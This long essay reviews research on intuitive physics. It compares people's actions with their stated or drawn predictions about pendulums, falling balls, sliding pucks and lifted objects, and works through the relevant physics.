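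The model's better fit need not come from flexibility, since the outward and impetus rules also had one adjustable number for the ball's flight, and the angled rule had four. Changing gravity makes the ball's path wider or narrower but never straight, so the students' responses still fit the right kind of path better than the wrong kinds tested. The experiment cannot show that students had the right scale as well as the right shape.

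The experiment also provides little evidence about other kinds of fall. It used only one ball, so a student who believes that heavy things fall faster had no occasion to act on that belief. *Evidence of weight-based representations of gravitational motion* reports that people's representations of vertical fall do follow such a rule. Smith and colleagues limit their claim to simple objects and to kinds of motion that people meet regularly. Their published abstract is also a little more cautious than the manuscript's. In the manuscript, they attribute the contrast between good and poor reasoning to different systems of knowledge rather than to one system that is better on some principles than on others. In the published version, they write that the contrast is not "driven solely by" such a single system, which leaves room for both explanations.

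### One system read out badly

The most serious alternative is that people have a single, accurate simulation and that drawing is a poor way to get information out of it. A student needs only one point on the path to place a bucket, but drawing the path means reading off many points in sequence, and an error in one may carry over to the next.

Smith and colleagues reply that people make the same mistakes in words. In earlier studies, people described wrong motions without drawing anything first, including students whom Hecht and Bertamini asked about the speed of a thrown ball. If a wrong drawing were only a garbled copy of an accurate simulation, a wrong description would have to be one too, and it is hard to see how random error could produce a sentence such as "it speeds up after it leaves the hand". The reply has some force, but its evidence comes from other people and other problems.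 None of the pendulum students had to describe the path, so nobody knows whether their descriptions would have matched their drawings.

The pendulum data count against purely random error. Random errors largely cancel when averaged over 32 students, so the average drawing should have shown roughly the same errors as the average catch. But the errors in the drawings tended to be opposite to those of the calibrated model. That comparison rests on only four pictures, but the estimate that drawings would have to be 96% noise also counts against purely random error.

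A systematic distortion is harder to dismiss. Smith and colleagues concede that someone who takes a few rough readings from a curved path might join them into something nearly straight. Twelve of the 22 students whose drawings the raters could classify had drawn slanting straight lines. In the second experiment, once students had seen the pendulum move, their usual error at the lowest point was to send the ball the right way along a path of the wrong shape. A flattened copy of an accurate path would look much like that. But flattening would not add the sideways speed that students' drawings gave the ball at the end of the swing, where it had none, so it can explain some of the errors but probably not all of them.

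The same uncertainty affects the claim that each student draws by a private rule. Students differed more in their drawings than in the other tasks. A student's errors correlated with the average errors of the others at 0.76 for catching and 0.53 for releasing, but at only 0.29 for drawing, with some students close to 0.9 and others well below zero. But students made only one drawing per picture, so we can't tell whether they would repeat the same unusual drawing, as they would if they followed a private rule, or draw something different each time because of noise.

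### How precise a drawing has to be

Students had to place the bucket precisely to catch the ball, but nobody had told them how the researchers would judge their drawings. They may reasonably have thought that the general direction was enough. In the first experiment, many did not even continue their lines to the edge of the picture.

Smith and colleagues treat this as compatible with their conclusion and use it to explain why people would switch between two systems. On their account, which they call metareasoning, people weigh the likely benefit of a way of thinking against the effort it takes. Simulation is worth the effort when success depends on the exact landing place, and a simple rule will do when a rough sketch seems to be enough. Later research has taken up the idea. *Integrating Simulation and Chain-of-thought Reasoning in Multimodal-Language Models For Physical Reasoning* (2026)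 describes two proposals. In one, people choose a strategy before they begin a task. In the other, they simulate some parts of a problem and use rules for the rest to save effort.

Some independent evidence supports the view that people can consult a simulation but often do not bother. Smith's thesis cites a study by Frick and colleagues in which people were usually wrong about how a pendulum's length affects its rhythm, but did considerably better if they first imagined the pendulum swinging. Evidently they could use what they knew to give an explicit answer once something prompted them to.

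The second experiment fits this account less well. Smith suggests that simulating from a diagram is hard because people must build the whole scene in their minds, whereas a moving display supplies most of it. By that reasoning, students who had watched the pendulum swing should have found simulation easier and drawn better paths, but they did not. Smith acknowledges this problem and suggests that people may be bad at judging which way of thinking is worth the effort.

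Low demands for precision are equally compatible with one system. A student might run an accurate simulation every time and copy the result carefully for the bucket but carelessly for the drawing. The second experiment required longer drawn paths, but students could have drawn those carelessly too. Neither experiment varied how exact a drawing had to be or rewarded students for accuracy, and Smith and colleagues describe changing the required precision as an important test for future work.

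People can sometimes draw motion fairly well. In *Neural Extrapolation of Motion for a Ball Rolling Down an Inclined Plane*, La Scaleia, Lacquaniti and Zago (2014) let a real ball roll down a slope, stopped it at the bottom, and asked people to trace in the air how it would have continued. Their hand movements matched the ball's path, speed and time of arrival at least in part. Tracing the motion in the air may use the same knowledge as catching the ball, whereas drawing a line on paper involves no timing. But the ball was also real and the problem was different from the pendulum one, so the study shows only that drawing doesn't necessarily stop people from using what they know about motion.

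The bucket task is close to a stated prediction, since moving a marker to where the ball will land is much like answering "where?" with a mouse. Catching differs from drawing in at least three ways: it requires a single place rather than a whole path, it has a clear standard of success, and it feels more like doing something. Asking students to mark only the landing place on paper, with a point for each correct mark, would show whether the first two differences are enough to explain the gap. Asking them to draw each path several times would show how much of any remaining gap is noise.

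## Actions that are better than the answers

The pendulum students only moved and clicked a mouse, so the experiment may be weak evidence of what people can do with a ball in their hands. Other researchers have studied people who threw, caught, hit, lifted or slid objects, and often report that these people acted in line with Newton's laws. But few of these researchers also asked the same people about the same event, so few of the studies can show a dissociation.

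### Throwing a ball from a table

Suppose a child pushes a tennis ball along a table so that it leaves the edge and lands on a target on the floor. The child has to choose a speed that suits both the distance of the target and the height of the table. A ball that leaves the edge horizontally at height $h$ reaches the floor after

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{g}}$$

however fast it is moving sideways, where $g$ is the strength of gravity. In that time it travels a horizontal distance $vt$. To land at distance $d$, it must therefore leave the table at a speed of

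$$v = \frac{d}{t} = d\sqrt{\frac{g}{2h}}$$

For a target one metre away, this comes to about 2.5 metres a second from a table 0.8 metres high, and about 5.0 metres a second from a platform 0.2 metres high. The lower platform requires a faster push because the ball has less time to cover the same distance. Someone who considered only the distance would push equally hard from both. At 3.5 metres a second, the ball would land 41 centimetres too far from the high table and 29 centimetres short from the low platform.

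Krist, Fieberg and Wilkening gave children this problem in 1993. According to Vicovaro, when the children propelled the ball by hand, the speeds they gave it depended correctly on both distance and height. When they had to predict the speed of a ball they could not see moving, they did not account for height.

Unlike the students who drew the pendulum's path in the wrong shape, the children left one of the two relevant quantities out of their predictions. They would have thrown badly if they had acted on that error. Vicovaro does not say whether the same children did both tasks. If different children did each task, those who threw well might also have predicted well.

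Children may also do better when they act because they get practice. A child who sees the ball land short can push harder next time, and after a few misses may find the right speed for each height without having expected height to matter. Children who only predict don't see where the ball lands, so they can't correct themselves this way. The first attempt from each new height would therefore be better evidence of what a child expected than an average over many attempts. However, children's actions were no better than their predictions when Krist had them launch the ball with a sling.

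In an experiment by Huber and Krist, described in *Intuitive physics of gravitational motion* (Vicovaro, Noventa and Battaglini, 2019), a ball rolled off a table and a rectangle hid its fall. One group rated how long the ball would take to reach the ground, and another pressed a mouse button when they imagined it landing. The button presses agreed better with the physics than the ratings did. According to Vicovaro's review, people who did not picture the motion let the ball's sideways speed affect their estimates, although the time depends only on the height of the fall.

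Here the two tasks were certainly given to different groups. The comparison is better than the pendulum experiment's in one respect, because both tasks required an estimate of the same quantity. But people who press a button at the moment they imagine a ball landing are barely acting on anything. Their advantage may come from imagining the fall in real time, which people could also do before answering in words.

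### Catching balls of different weights

Most people believe that heavier objects fall faster than lighter ones, and they greatly overestimate the difference. Vicovaro and colleagues give the example of two identical plastic bottles, one full of water and one empty, dropped together from a height of one metre. The bottles land almost together, but most people expect the full one to land well before the empty one. Children as young as five or six hold this belief, as do some university physics students. People hold it even when they can handle the objects before making their predictions.

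Vicovaro suggests that the belief that heavier objects fall faster comes from holding things. A steel ball presses down on the hand much harder than a polystyrene ball of the same size, and people may take the force they feel as a guide to how fast the ball will fall. They overlook that the heavier ball also needs more force to speed it up. In a vacuum, the two effects cancel exactly.

In air they do not quite cancel, so the belief contains some truth. Vicovaro and colleagues write the acceleration of a falling sphere as

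$$a = g\left(1 - \frac{v^2}{v_\infty^2}\right)$$

where $v$ is its current speed and $v_\infty$ is its terminal speed, at which air resistance balances its weight. For spheres 6.5 centimetres across, they calculate a terminal speed of about 24 metres a second for a wooden one weighing 55 grams, and about 7 metres a second for a polystyrene one weighing 5 grams. The polystyrene sphere gets much closer to its limit during a short fall, so air slows it more. Over a fall of 2.2 metres, the wooden sphere takes 674 milliseconds and the polystyrene one 717. A person with perfect knowledge of physics would therefore expect the wooden sphere to land 43 milliseconds sooner.

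Zago and Lacquaniti (2005), in *Cognitive, perceptual and action-oriented representations of falling objects*, argue that people may represent a fall differently when they act on it than when they judge it. They note that people's understanding of simple falls can be surprisingly inaccurate, while their physical interactions with falling objects are often very accurate. Much of the argument about weight comes from Lacquaniti and Maioli (1989), *The role of preparation in tuning anticipatory and reflex responses during catching*. They had people catch balls of different masses that fell from different heights, and recorded the electrical activity of their arm muscles.

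Most of the muscles began their main build-up of activity about 100 milliseconds before the ball arrived. *Visuomotor Interactions and Perceptual Judgments in Virtual Reality* (La Scaleia, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2020) cites the experiment as evidence that catch timing stays the same over a wide range of masses. If a catcher had expected a heavy ball to land 50 milliseconds sooner than it did, and had timed the catch accordingly, the muscles would have started to tense 150 milliseconds before impact.

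The catchers did use the ball's weight to prepare for the force of the impact, which depends heavily on weight. The strength of their muscle activity increased with the ball's expected momentum on impact, which is its mass multiplied by its speed. Weight hardly matters for the timing of their preparation, and they did not use it for that.

This is weaker evidence of a dissociation than it first appears. The evidence that people think heavy things fall faster comes from studies with other participants, so nobody knows what these catchers would have said. They could also see the ball and respond to its actual motion, so a false expectation about how fast it would fall had little chance to affect the catch. When people know a ball's height and mass but can't see it, they can still catch it, but they no longer tense their muscles consistently in advance.

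Vicovaro and colleagues came closer to a fair test because they hid part of the fall and gave the same 30 students both a rating task and a timing task. The students first held a real wooden sphere and a real polystyrene one. In the rating task, they watched a life-size image of one of the spheres fall down a wall and rated how natural the fall looked from 0 to 100. In the timing task, the sphere vanished partway down and they pressed a key when they thought it had hit the floor. Some students did the rating task first, and others did the timing task first.

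The ratings showed the belief clearly. The students rated a wooden sphere falling at 2.1 times normal gravity about as natural as one falling at 0.9 times, the roughly correct value allowing for air resistance. They rated a polystyrene sphere falling at half of normal gravity about as natural as one falling correctly. They therefore accepted a wooden sphere that would reach the floor in 462 milliseconds instead of 705.

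Weight affected the timing of the key presses much less. On average, the students expected the wooden sphere to land 29 milliseconds before the polystyrene one. The true gap was 43 milliseconds, but the difference between the two figures was not statistically reliable. The effect of weight on their timing was therefore about right, whereas their ratings did not reflect its effect accurately.

Vicovaro and colleagues offer two explanations for this small effect. The students may have weakly applied their explicit belief that heavy things fall fast. Or they may have learned an automatic association between weight and speed from watching real objects fall, which would make their timing more accurate. Their data fit both explanations. An experiment by Kozhevnikov and Hegarty gives some support to the second, because people remembered a falling target as having vanished slightly lower if it had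 seemed heavy.

The students' timing was otherwise poor. On average, each of the 30 pressed too late. With accelerating falls, they were late by 319 milliseconds when the last 45% of the path was hidden, and by 483 milliseconds when the last 78% was. Their delays became shorter as the falls became faster, whereas expecting normal gravity during the hidden part should have made them early for slow falls and late for fast ones. They got the difference between wood and polystyrene about right but the fall itself badly wrong, so it is hard to class the key press as simply a better or a worse readout than the rating.

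### Hitting a ball and judging its motion

La Scaleia and colleagues compared an action with a judgment more directly, by testing both in the same 16 people with the same event. In each trial, a virtual ball rolled down a gentle slope, went over the edge and fell through a box. The participant swung a short plastic cylinder to hit the ball as it came out, then reported whether the ball's whole motion had looked natural or unnatural. In one session the front of the box was transparent, and in the other it was opaque and hid the start of the fall.

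The researchers changed the strength of gravity separately for the slope and for the fall. A ball on such a slope speeds up at only about 9% of the rate of a falling ball, so participants needed some expectation of how things fall to anticipate the ball's motion, and could not simply continue the motion they had just seen.

| Gravity on the slope | Gravity in the air | Average timing of the swing | Trials judged natural (median) |
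|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 14 ms early | 83% |
| Half | Half | 89 ms early | 67% |
| Double | Double | 47 ms late | 27% |
| Normal | Half | 85 ms early | 58% |
| Normal | Double | 59 ms late | 42% |

Participants timed their swings well only when gravity was normal throughout, when their error of 14 milliseconds was not reliably different from zero. They swung early when the ball fell too slowly and late when it fell too fast, as people would if they always assumed normal gravity. To check this, La Scaleia and colleagues worked out where the ball would have been if it had fallen normally after leaving the slope. The average swing in each of the five conditions was between 2 and 17 milliseconds early for that imaginary ball.

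Participants who swung too early, by 89 milliseconds for example, did so because they expected the ball to fall as it would on Earth, not because they were clumsy or didn't understand how balls fall. Seeing the ball roll down the slope at half or double gravity did not change how they expected it to fall, and their timing did not reliably improve over 12 repetitions. Being able to see the start of the fall also made little difference.

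But the judgments also favoured normal gravity, since participants were more likely to call the motion natural when gravity was normal throughout than in any other condition. The experiment therefore doesn't show that action is better than judgment, although it was well suited to do so. It shows at most that the judgments were less exact. With half gravity throughout, participants typically called the ball's motion natural in two thirds of the trials, and they differed a great deal from one another.

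La Scaleia and colleagues think the two measures agreed in their experiment, though they had disagreed in others, because participants could tell how big and how far away the ball was. Their virtual room was a life-size copy of a furnished laboratory with a human figure in it. In an earlier study by other researchers, people who saw two balls fly across a blank background were poor at judging which was under stronger gravity. A blank background leaves viewers to guess the distance, as the pendulum display did. This suggests that some of the reported advantage of action may come from giving people a fuller view of the scene when they act than when they judge.

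But the two measures were not fully independent. Participants always judged the ball after trying to hit it, and they were less likely to call its motion natural when they had timed the swing badly, even after the researchers controlled for gravity. They may have treated a miss as a sign that something was wrong with the ball. If so, their judgments were accurate partly because of the action. The judgments also required participants only to recognise a motion, not to predict one.

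### Lifting objects of different sizes

In the size-weight illusion, the smaller of two objects of equal weight feels heavier. The illusion is useful for comparing action with judgment because people have to choose how hard to grip and lift an object before they can feel its weight. The force they use at the start of a lift therefore shows what weight they are prepared for.

Flanagan and Beltzner (2000), in *Independence of perceptual and sensorimotor predictions in the size-weight illusion*, had people repeatedly lift two objects of equal weight but different size. People learned to lift both objects with forces suited to their true weight, but the smaller one still felt heavier. Neither clumsiness nor a difference between groups explains this result, since the same people lifted the objects accurately and misjudged their weight.

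The size-weight illusion differs in two ways from a case in which someone gives a wrong answer but acts correctly. First, the lifting becomes accurate only with practice. People tend to use more force for the larger object on the first attempt, which is a mistake, and they learn from each lift whether they used too much or too little. Second, a person who says the small object feels heavier is reporting a sensation, not a belief about its weight, so the disagreement is between action and feeling. The small object still feels heavier to someone who has just seen on a scale that the two weigh the same.

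Experience of handling objects does not always help people answer questions about handling them, either. Vicovaro describes a study in which participants saw pictures of upright rods and judged which of two would topple sooner and which would be harder to balance. The time a rod takes to fall depends on the height of its centre of mass and not on its weight, so a heavy rod and a light one of the same shape are equally hard to balance. Slightly over 40% of the participants thought the heavier rod would fall faster, and slightly over 70% thought it would be harder to balance. The researchers asked about balancing to draw on people's experience of movement, but that question produced more errors than the more abstract question about falling. The participants did not balance any rods, so the study does not compare their answers with their actions.

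### Sliding an object to a target

Pushing a glass along a counter so that it stops in front of someone is a common action with a fairly complicated rule behind it. Suppose a constant force $F$ pushes an object of mass $m$ for a time $t$, and the force is strong enough that friction during the push hardly matters. The object leaves with speed $v = Ft/m$. Friction then slows it at a rate $\mu g$, where $\mu$ measures how rough the contact is, and it stops after a distance $d = v^2/(2\mu g)$. Putting the two together gives the length of push required:

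$$t = \frac{m}{F}\sqrt{2\mu g d}$$

An object twice as heavy needs a push twice as long, but a target twice as far away needs a push only about 1.4 times as long, and one four times as far away needs a push twice as long. Mass matters only during the push. After that, a heavy object and a light one moving at the same speed on the same surface slide the same distance before stopping, because the heavier one has more friction acting on it but also takes more force to slow down.

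Neupärtl, Tatai and Rothkopf (2020) studied this with virtual pucks, which people pushed harder by holding down a button for longer. To reach the target, they had to press for a time proportional to the puck's mass and to the square root of the distance. The researchers conclude that people's presses were consistent with Newton's laws. People could also work out which pucks were heavier by watching them collide, and then use this when sliding them. That makes it less likely that they had just learned a separate press for each puck by trial and error.

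Vicovaro describes a related experiment in immersive virtual reality, in which people propelled real pucks of different masses towards targets at different distances. Their pushes again fitted a correct Newtonian model, but people who did a more abstract version with a keyboard and monitor used a simpler rule. Both versions measured action, so the difference between them doesn't show a gap between what people do and what they say.

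Tatai, Straub and Rothkopf (2023) extended the sliding problem to friction and risk, and report that people's actions were again consistent with Newton's laws. Friction enters the formula in the same way as distance, so a surface with four times the friction needs a push twice as long. Risk makes the actions harder to interpret. Suppose a puck is worth more the closer it stops to the edge of a table, but nothing if it falls off, and that a person's slides scatter around the intended stopping point with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. If the person aims 10 centimetres short of the edge, about one puck in six will fall off, compared with about one in 44 if they aim 20 centimetres short. An observer who didn't know about the penalty might see the pucks stop short and conclude that the person had misjudged how slippery the table was.

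These experiments provide good evidence that people can take mass, distance and friction into account when they slide things. But the experiments measured only how people pushed the pucks, not what the same people would have said about pushing them, so they don't establish a dissociation between actions and answers. Someone who has just slid a heavy puck accurately might say, wrongly, that a target twice as far away needs a push twice as long. They might equally say that it needs a somewhat longer push, which would agree with their action.

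## Actions that follow the wrong physics

People's accuracy at throwing, swinging and sliding objects does not show that their actions are generally a better guide to what they expect than their answers. People sometimes act on the same false belief they state, or act wrongly despite answering correctly. The rule that fits their actions can also change when they do much the same task with a different movement or tool.

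### Dropping, pushing and steering

The woman who says a ball will fall straight down but lets it go early is hypothetical. McCloskey, Washburn and Felch (1983) asked real people to drop a ball on a target while walking. Many let go directly above the target, which would be correct if the ball fell straight down.

In Krist's study, the children who believed the ball would fall straight down let go later than the others. They received no feedback, so they could not correct a late release on the next attempt and had to rely on what they expected. The target was sometimes on the floor and sometimes on a table, which changes the correct release point. At the woman's pace, a ball held one metre up must leave the hand 63 centimetres before a target on the floor, but only about 32 centimetres before one on a table 75 centimetres high. Someone who believes the ball falls straight down would release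 it at the same point for both.

The children let go later, but not necessarily directly above the target, so they may have acted on their belief only in part. Age could also explain some of the delay, since both the belief and the ability to carry out a planned release varied with age. But three further experiments also supported the conclusion that children use their naive beliefs to plan their actions.

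The children may instead have been acting on what they saw. A ball dropped by a moving person keeps pace with that person, so it can seem to fall straight down to anyone watching the person instead of the background. This illusion might lead children both to say "straight down" and to let go late. Krist's data suggest that the belief does not come directly from a perceptual illusion, which makes it more likely that the belief itself shaped when they let go.

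McCloskey and Kohl (1983) found that some people's actions also matched the belief that an object keeps curving after it leaves a curved path. When people had to send a puck along a curved course, some moved it in an arc before letting go, apparently expecting it to keep turning.

*The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief* describes an experiment that seems to contradict this. People again tended to predict that a ball would curve after leaving a curved tube, but they were more accurate when they had to catch a real ball coming out of one. The title overstates the result, because a person catching a ball can watch it. If the ball travels half a metre at one metre a second before it reaches the hand, the catcher has half a second to see that it is going straight and move accordingly. A person pushing a puck has to choose the movement before seeing where the puck will go.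 People may therefore act on a false belief when they push a puck and still catch a ball that does not move as they expected.

A push adds to the motion an object already has. If a push has set an object moving right, an equally strong push upward sends it off diagonally, at 45 degrees. Sending it straight up also requires a push to the left, to cancel the motion to the right. *Unlearning Aristotelian Physics* describes elementary school children who controlled a simulated object that obeyed Newton's laws. They expected it to move in whatever direction they had last pushed it.

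An undergraduate who had taken physics used largely the same strategies as the children, and classroom training seemed to have had little influence. This is only one person, but the case is a reason not to assume that someone who has learned the right rule will act on it. Expecting an object to go in the direction it was last pushed is also quite reasonable in ordinary life. Friction soon stops most things people push, so a book on a table does roughly that.

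### Right answers with wrong responses

People who know the right physics may also fail to apply it when they respond quickly. When a moving target vanishes, people tend to remember it travelling slightly further than it did. Psychologists call this forward shift representational momentum. Its size depends on how the target was moving, so researchers have used it to study what people expect without asking them to explain anything.

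In Kozhevnikov and Hegarty's (2001) study of targets moving upward, smaller targets produced larger forward shifts. This fits the belief that lighter objects rise faster because gravity uses up less of their impetus. In a vacuum, however, two objects thrown upward at the same speed rise equally high, whatever they weigh. Even participants who knew the relevant Newtonian principles showed the effect.

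Air makes the belief more wrong. The formula given earlier for a falling sphere changes only its sign for a rising one, because air resistance now acts in the same direction as gravity:

$$a = g\left(1 + \frac{v^2}{v_\infty^2}\right)$$

Here $a$ is the rate at which the sphere slows down. At five metres a second, the 55-gram wooden sphere slows at about 1.04 times the rate from gravity alone and the 5-gram polystyrene sphere at about 1.5 times, so the lighter sphere rises less far. If people had learned from watching objects in air, their memory should have shifted further for heavy rising objects than for light ones.

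Freyd and Jones (1994) found a similar effect with a spiral tube. The forward shift was larger when an object left the tube along a curved path than along a straight one, again even among people who knew the physics. People generally show a larger shift for motion they expect, so the result suggests that the participants expected the curve at some level.

White (2012), in *The impetus theory in judgments about object motion*, argues that these shifts are the visual system's best estimates of where an object will be, made to help people intercept it. A person reaching for a moving object needs to know where it will be when the hand arrives, so a position slightly ahead may be more useful than the last one seen. If White is right, the shifts may not come from a belief in impetus. He thinks people's spoken and drawn predictions, however, come from their experience of acting on objects, which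 suggests to them that whatever causes a motion passes its own properties on to the thing it moves.

On White's account, a physics student's memory shift would be a practical adjustment, not a second, false theory of motion that the student keeps alongside the true one. An account of this kind still has to explain why size matters for rising objects and why a curved exit produces a larger shift than a straight one. In either case, remembering a position shows what a person expects, but it is weaker evidence about how the person would catch or throw, because it is not an attempt to achieve anything in the world.

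Mazzoni and Krakauer (2006) showed that people can also know the right answer and still fail to follow it in a deliberate movement. Participants moved a cursor to a target while a computer rotated the cursor's path, so that it moved at an angle to the hand. The researchers told them how to counter the rotation by aiming to the other side of the target by the same angle. This worked at first, but then their movements drifted off target, even though the instructions were still correct.

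To see why, suppose the computer rotates the cursor 45 degrees clockwise and the person aims 45 degrees anticlockwise of the target. With clockwise angles counted as positive, the cursor's direction relative to the target is

$$c = a + u + r$$

where $a$ is the direction in which the person means to aim, $u$ is an adjustment that the person does not notice making, and $r$ is the rotation. At first $a$ is −45, $u$ is zero and $r$ is 45, so the cursor goes straight to the target. But it also goes 45 degrees away from where the person aimed. The motor system treats that difference as an error and gradually turns the hand anticlockwise to reduce it. If each reach removed 2% of the remaining difference, $u$ would be about −15 degrees after 20 reaches, and the cursor would miss by 15 degrees on the anticlockwise side.

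The person could still say correctly that the rotation was 45 degrees. But the hand now points 60 degrees away from the target, because a plan based on a 45-degree rotation is added to an automatic adjustment that has so far made up for only 15 degrees. An observer who knew the target but saw only the hand would infer that the person believed the rotation was 60 degrees, which matches neither the person's explicit knowledge nor the automatic adjustment.

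Taylor, Krakauer and Ivry (2014) separated the two by asking people to report where they were aiming before each reach. Subtracting the reported aim from the actual direction of the hand gives the unreported adjustment. In the example, the hand points to −60 degrees and the person reports an aim of −45, so the adjustment is −15. An observer needs the reports to tell what the action consists of, as well as what the person expects, because someone who aimed at −60 with no adjustment would have moved in exactly the same way.

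The method assumes that people report their aim accurately and that any difference between that aim and their movement is automatic. If someone rounded a complicated intention to the nearest convenient direction, the method would count the rounding error as automatic adjustment. Asking people where they are aiming may also encourage them to think about it. And a rotated cursor is an artificial device that people have to learn to use in the laboratory, whereas they have years of practice with falling objects. The drift shows that a movement can stop following a correct explicit rule, but it doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary objects.

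### Different rules for different movements

Several experiments suggest that a person's actions do not all reflect the same internal model, as they should if each person had one model for guiding action and a separate set of rules for answering questions.

Zago and colleagues (2004) found that people timed a punch at a descending target as if gravity were speeding it up, but timed a click as if it would keep a steady speed. Suppose someone last looks at the target when it is a distance $h$ above the meeting point and moving down at speed $v$. The time left depends on which of these motions the person expects:

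$$t_{\text{steady}} = \frac{h}{v}, \qquad t_{\text{falling}} = \frac{\sqrt{v^2 + 2gh} - v}{g}$$

A target one metre away and moving downward at two metres a second arrives in 0.50 seconds if its speed stays constant and in 0.29 seconds if gravity accelerates it. A person who ignored gravity would therefore respond about 210 milliseconds late to a falling target, and a person who assumed gravity would respond about 210 milliseconds early to a target moving at a steady speed. Either error is evidence of the motion the person expected, provided that researchers can rule out a general tendency to respond early or late.

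The key presses recorded by Vicovaro and colleagues look rather like these clicks. Their students pressed 164 milliseconds later when the display hid the last 78% of the fall than when it hid the last 45%. If the students had assumed that the sphere kept the speed it had when it vanished, then in a fall lasting 0.7 seconds they would have pressed about 30 milliseconds late with the shorter part hidden and about 210 with the longer part, a similar increase of 180 milliseconds. The remaining delay, about 280 milliseconds in both conditions, could be general slowness in pressing the key.

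The steady-speed rule would also explain why the students' delays shortened as the falls became faster, which an expectation of normal gravity could not explain. The calculation is rough because the experiment included falls of different durations, but it suggests that Zago's result for clicks may not be limited to one laboratory's display.

Punching may make people expect gravity because the hand really hits an object, while a click is a response to a picture. But the target does not have to be real. In a study by La Scaleia and colleagues, people who swung at a virtual ball timed their swings as if it would fall under normal gravity. The important difference may therefore be the movement, the realism of the scene, or both.

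The sliding tasks show a similar split. *Naturalistic embodied interactions elicit intuitive physical behaviour in accordance with Newtonian physics* (Neupärtl, Rothkopf and Tatai, 2021) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which people followed a Newtonian rule when they slid real pucks by hand, even without seeing the result, but used a simpler, linear rule with a keyboard.

Scaling the pushing time in direct proportion to distance causes large errors, because under a constant push the puck slides a distance proportional to the square of the pushing time. Suppose someone knows exactly how long to push for a target two metres away and scales from there. For a target at one metre, this person pushes for half as long, and the puck stops short at 50 centimetres. For a target at four metres, the person pushes for twice as long, and the puck overshoots, sliding eight metres.

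A year earlier, Neupärtl, Tatai and Rothkopf had reported button presses that did follow the correct square-root rule, so the later result doesn't show that people can't use a key correctly. Feedback might explain the difference, since people who see where their pucks stop can learn how long to press. A newer experiment from the same group gives some idea of how people start and how much they learn.

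Tatai, Ürüm and colleagues, in *Physical reasoning during motor learning aids people in transferring mass*, had 16 people play an online game in which they held down the space bar to compress a spring and let go to launch a puck. The puck slid a distance

$$y = \frac{x^k}{m}$$

where $x$ is the length of the press, $m$ is the puck's mass and $k$ depends on the spring. The game had three pucks and three springs. With $k = 1$, doubling the press doubled the distance. With $k = 2$, it quadrupled the distance, and with $k = 0.5$ it multiplied the distance by only 1.4.

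The researchers then worked backwards from the presses to what the players seemed to believe. Someone who wants to reach a target at distance $d$, and believes that the mass is $m'$ and the exponent $k'$, should press for

$$x = (m'd)^{1/k'}$$

Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line. Its slope gives the implied belief about the spring, and its height gives the implied belief about the mass. The estimate assumes that players were trying to stop the puck at the target, a fairly safe assumption because their pay depended on precision.

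One group used the same spring for three blocks of trials while the puck changed, and the other group got a new spring in every block. The table shows the exponent that best fitted each group's presses.

| Spring and stage | Correct exponent | Same spring for three blocks | New spring every block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear spring, before any feedback | 1 | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| Linear spring, after practice | 1 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
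| Quadratic spring, first block | 2 | 1.64 | 1.96 |
| Quadratic spring, third block | 2 | 1.79 | 1.24 |
| Square-root spring, third block | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

Players started close to a linear rule, which happened to suit the spring they began with. For an ordinary spring, the exponent would be 2, because the stored energy grows with the square of the compression and friction stops a puck after a distance proportional to its energy. The near-linear start agrees with what Neupärtl and colleagues found for key presses. It may be more a default assumption that doubling the input doubles the output than a belief about springs.

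With practice, players could move well away from this starting point, but not always far enough. With the square-root spring, they stayed closer to a straight line than to the true curve, so they hit near targets quite precisely but left the puck short of distant ones. With an exponent of 0.84, a player who hit a one-metre target exactly would send the puck only about 2.3 metres towards a target at four metres.

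When the group that kept changing springs first used the quadratic spring, its implied exponent was 1.96, very close to the correct value of 2. The third time, with a different puck, it was only 1.24. For a target four times as far away, the correct press is twice as long, but an exponent of 1.24 calls for one about three times as long. The same players pressed as if their beliefs about the spring had changed considerably. Tatai and colleagues suggest that switching springs may have hurt performance. The groups were small, so the exact figures may be imprecise.

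Knowledge of mass carried over better. When players first used a familiar puck and a familiar spring together, the researchers hid the results of the first 25 launches. In the group that kept each spring for three blocks, switching to a puck 0.15 kilograms lighter reduced the implied mass by 0.05 kilograms once and 0.10 another time. Switching to a puck 0.30 kilograms heavier increased it by 0.29 and 0.17. The implied mass always changed in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. The pucks also differed in size on the screen, so assuming that larger things are heavier may have helped players. What players had learned about a spring did not carry over to a new puck.

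These results may help explain why, in Krist's study, children who threw a ball accurately by hand were no more accurate with a sling than in their predictions. A child with a sling has to know what speed the ball needs and how far to pull to produce that speed. In an ideal elastic sling, speed is proportional to pull, so the pull needed depends on height in the same way as the speed needed in throwing. A child might have learned this relation for throwing by hand and still not apply it to the sling.

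One person can have several action-implied beliefs about the same kind of event. Someone may slide a puck by hand as if distance grew with the square of effort, but press a key as if distance grew in direct proportion to effort. Each belief describes only how one kind of action fits the world, so any claim about a person's action-implied belief has to specify the action.

The evidence for such disagreements is stronger across conditions than within individuals. For example, groups who punch and groups who click could differ even if each person used only one rule. The spring game comes closer to showing a disagreement within individuals, since each group's implied exponent for the same spring changed over the session. The rotated cursor gives the clearest case, because a single reach combines a plan and an adjustment that reflect different rotations.

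### Why a mouse was enough for the pendulum

The students in the pendulum study used only a mouse, but their actions were consistent with Newton's laws. If clicks and key presses always led people to use crude rules, these students should have done worse. So the difference between real objects and screens can't be the whole explanation.

Part of the answer may be how much a person has to know about the control. The pendulum students had to work out where the ball would go, but not how a hand movement would turn into a speed. The puck and sling tasks required both. Someone with an accurate internal model of sliding could still miss badly because the effect of holding down a key for half a second is arbitrary and unfamiliar. On this view, the linear rule reflects what people assume about the key, not how they think the puck slides. This fits the finding that players in the spring game failed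 to apply what they knew about springs to a new puck.

This does not explain the clicks in the experiment by Zago and colleagues, since clicking when a target arrives is at least as simple as clicking to cut a cord. But clicking when a falling target arrives requires judging a moment in time, whereas the pendulum students chose a place for the bucket or cut the cord while the ball was still in view. They never had to indicate when the hidden ball would land.

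The rule of steady speed is also much less useful for the pendulum. It gives a late but sensible answer for a target that is already moving down. But a ball released at the lowest point of its swing is moving horizontally, and would never reach the bucket if it kept its speed and direction, so students had to allow for gravity in some way. Smith and colleagues read the work of Zago's group as suggesting that people ignore gravitational acceleration when they predict. They note that this implies only that the ball should travel in a straight line, and does not specify the direction.

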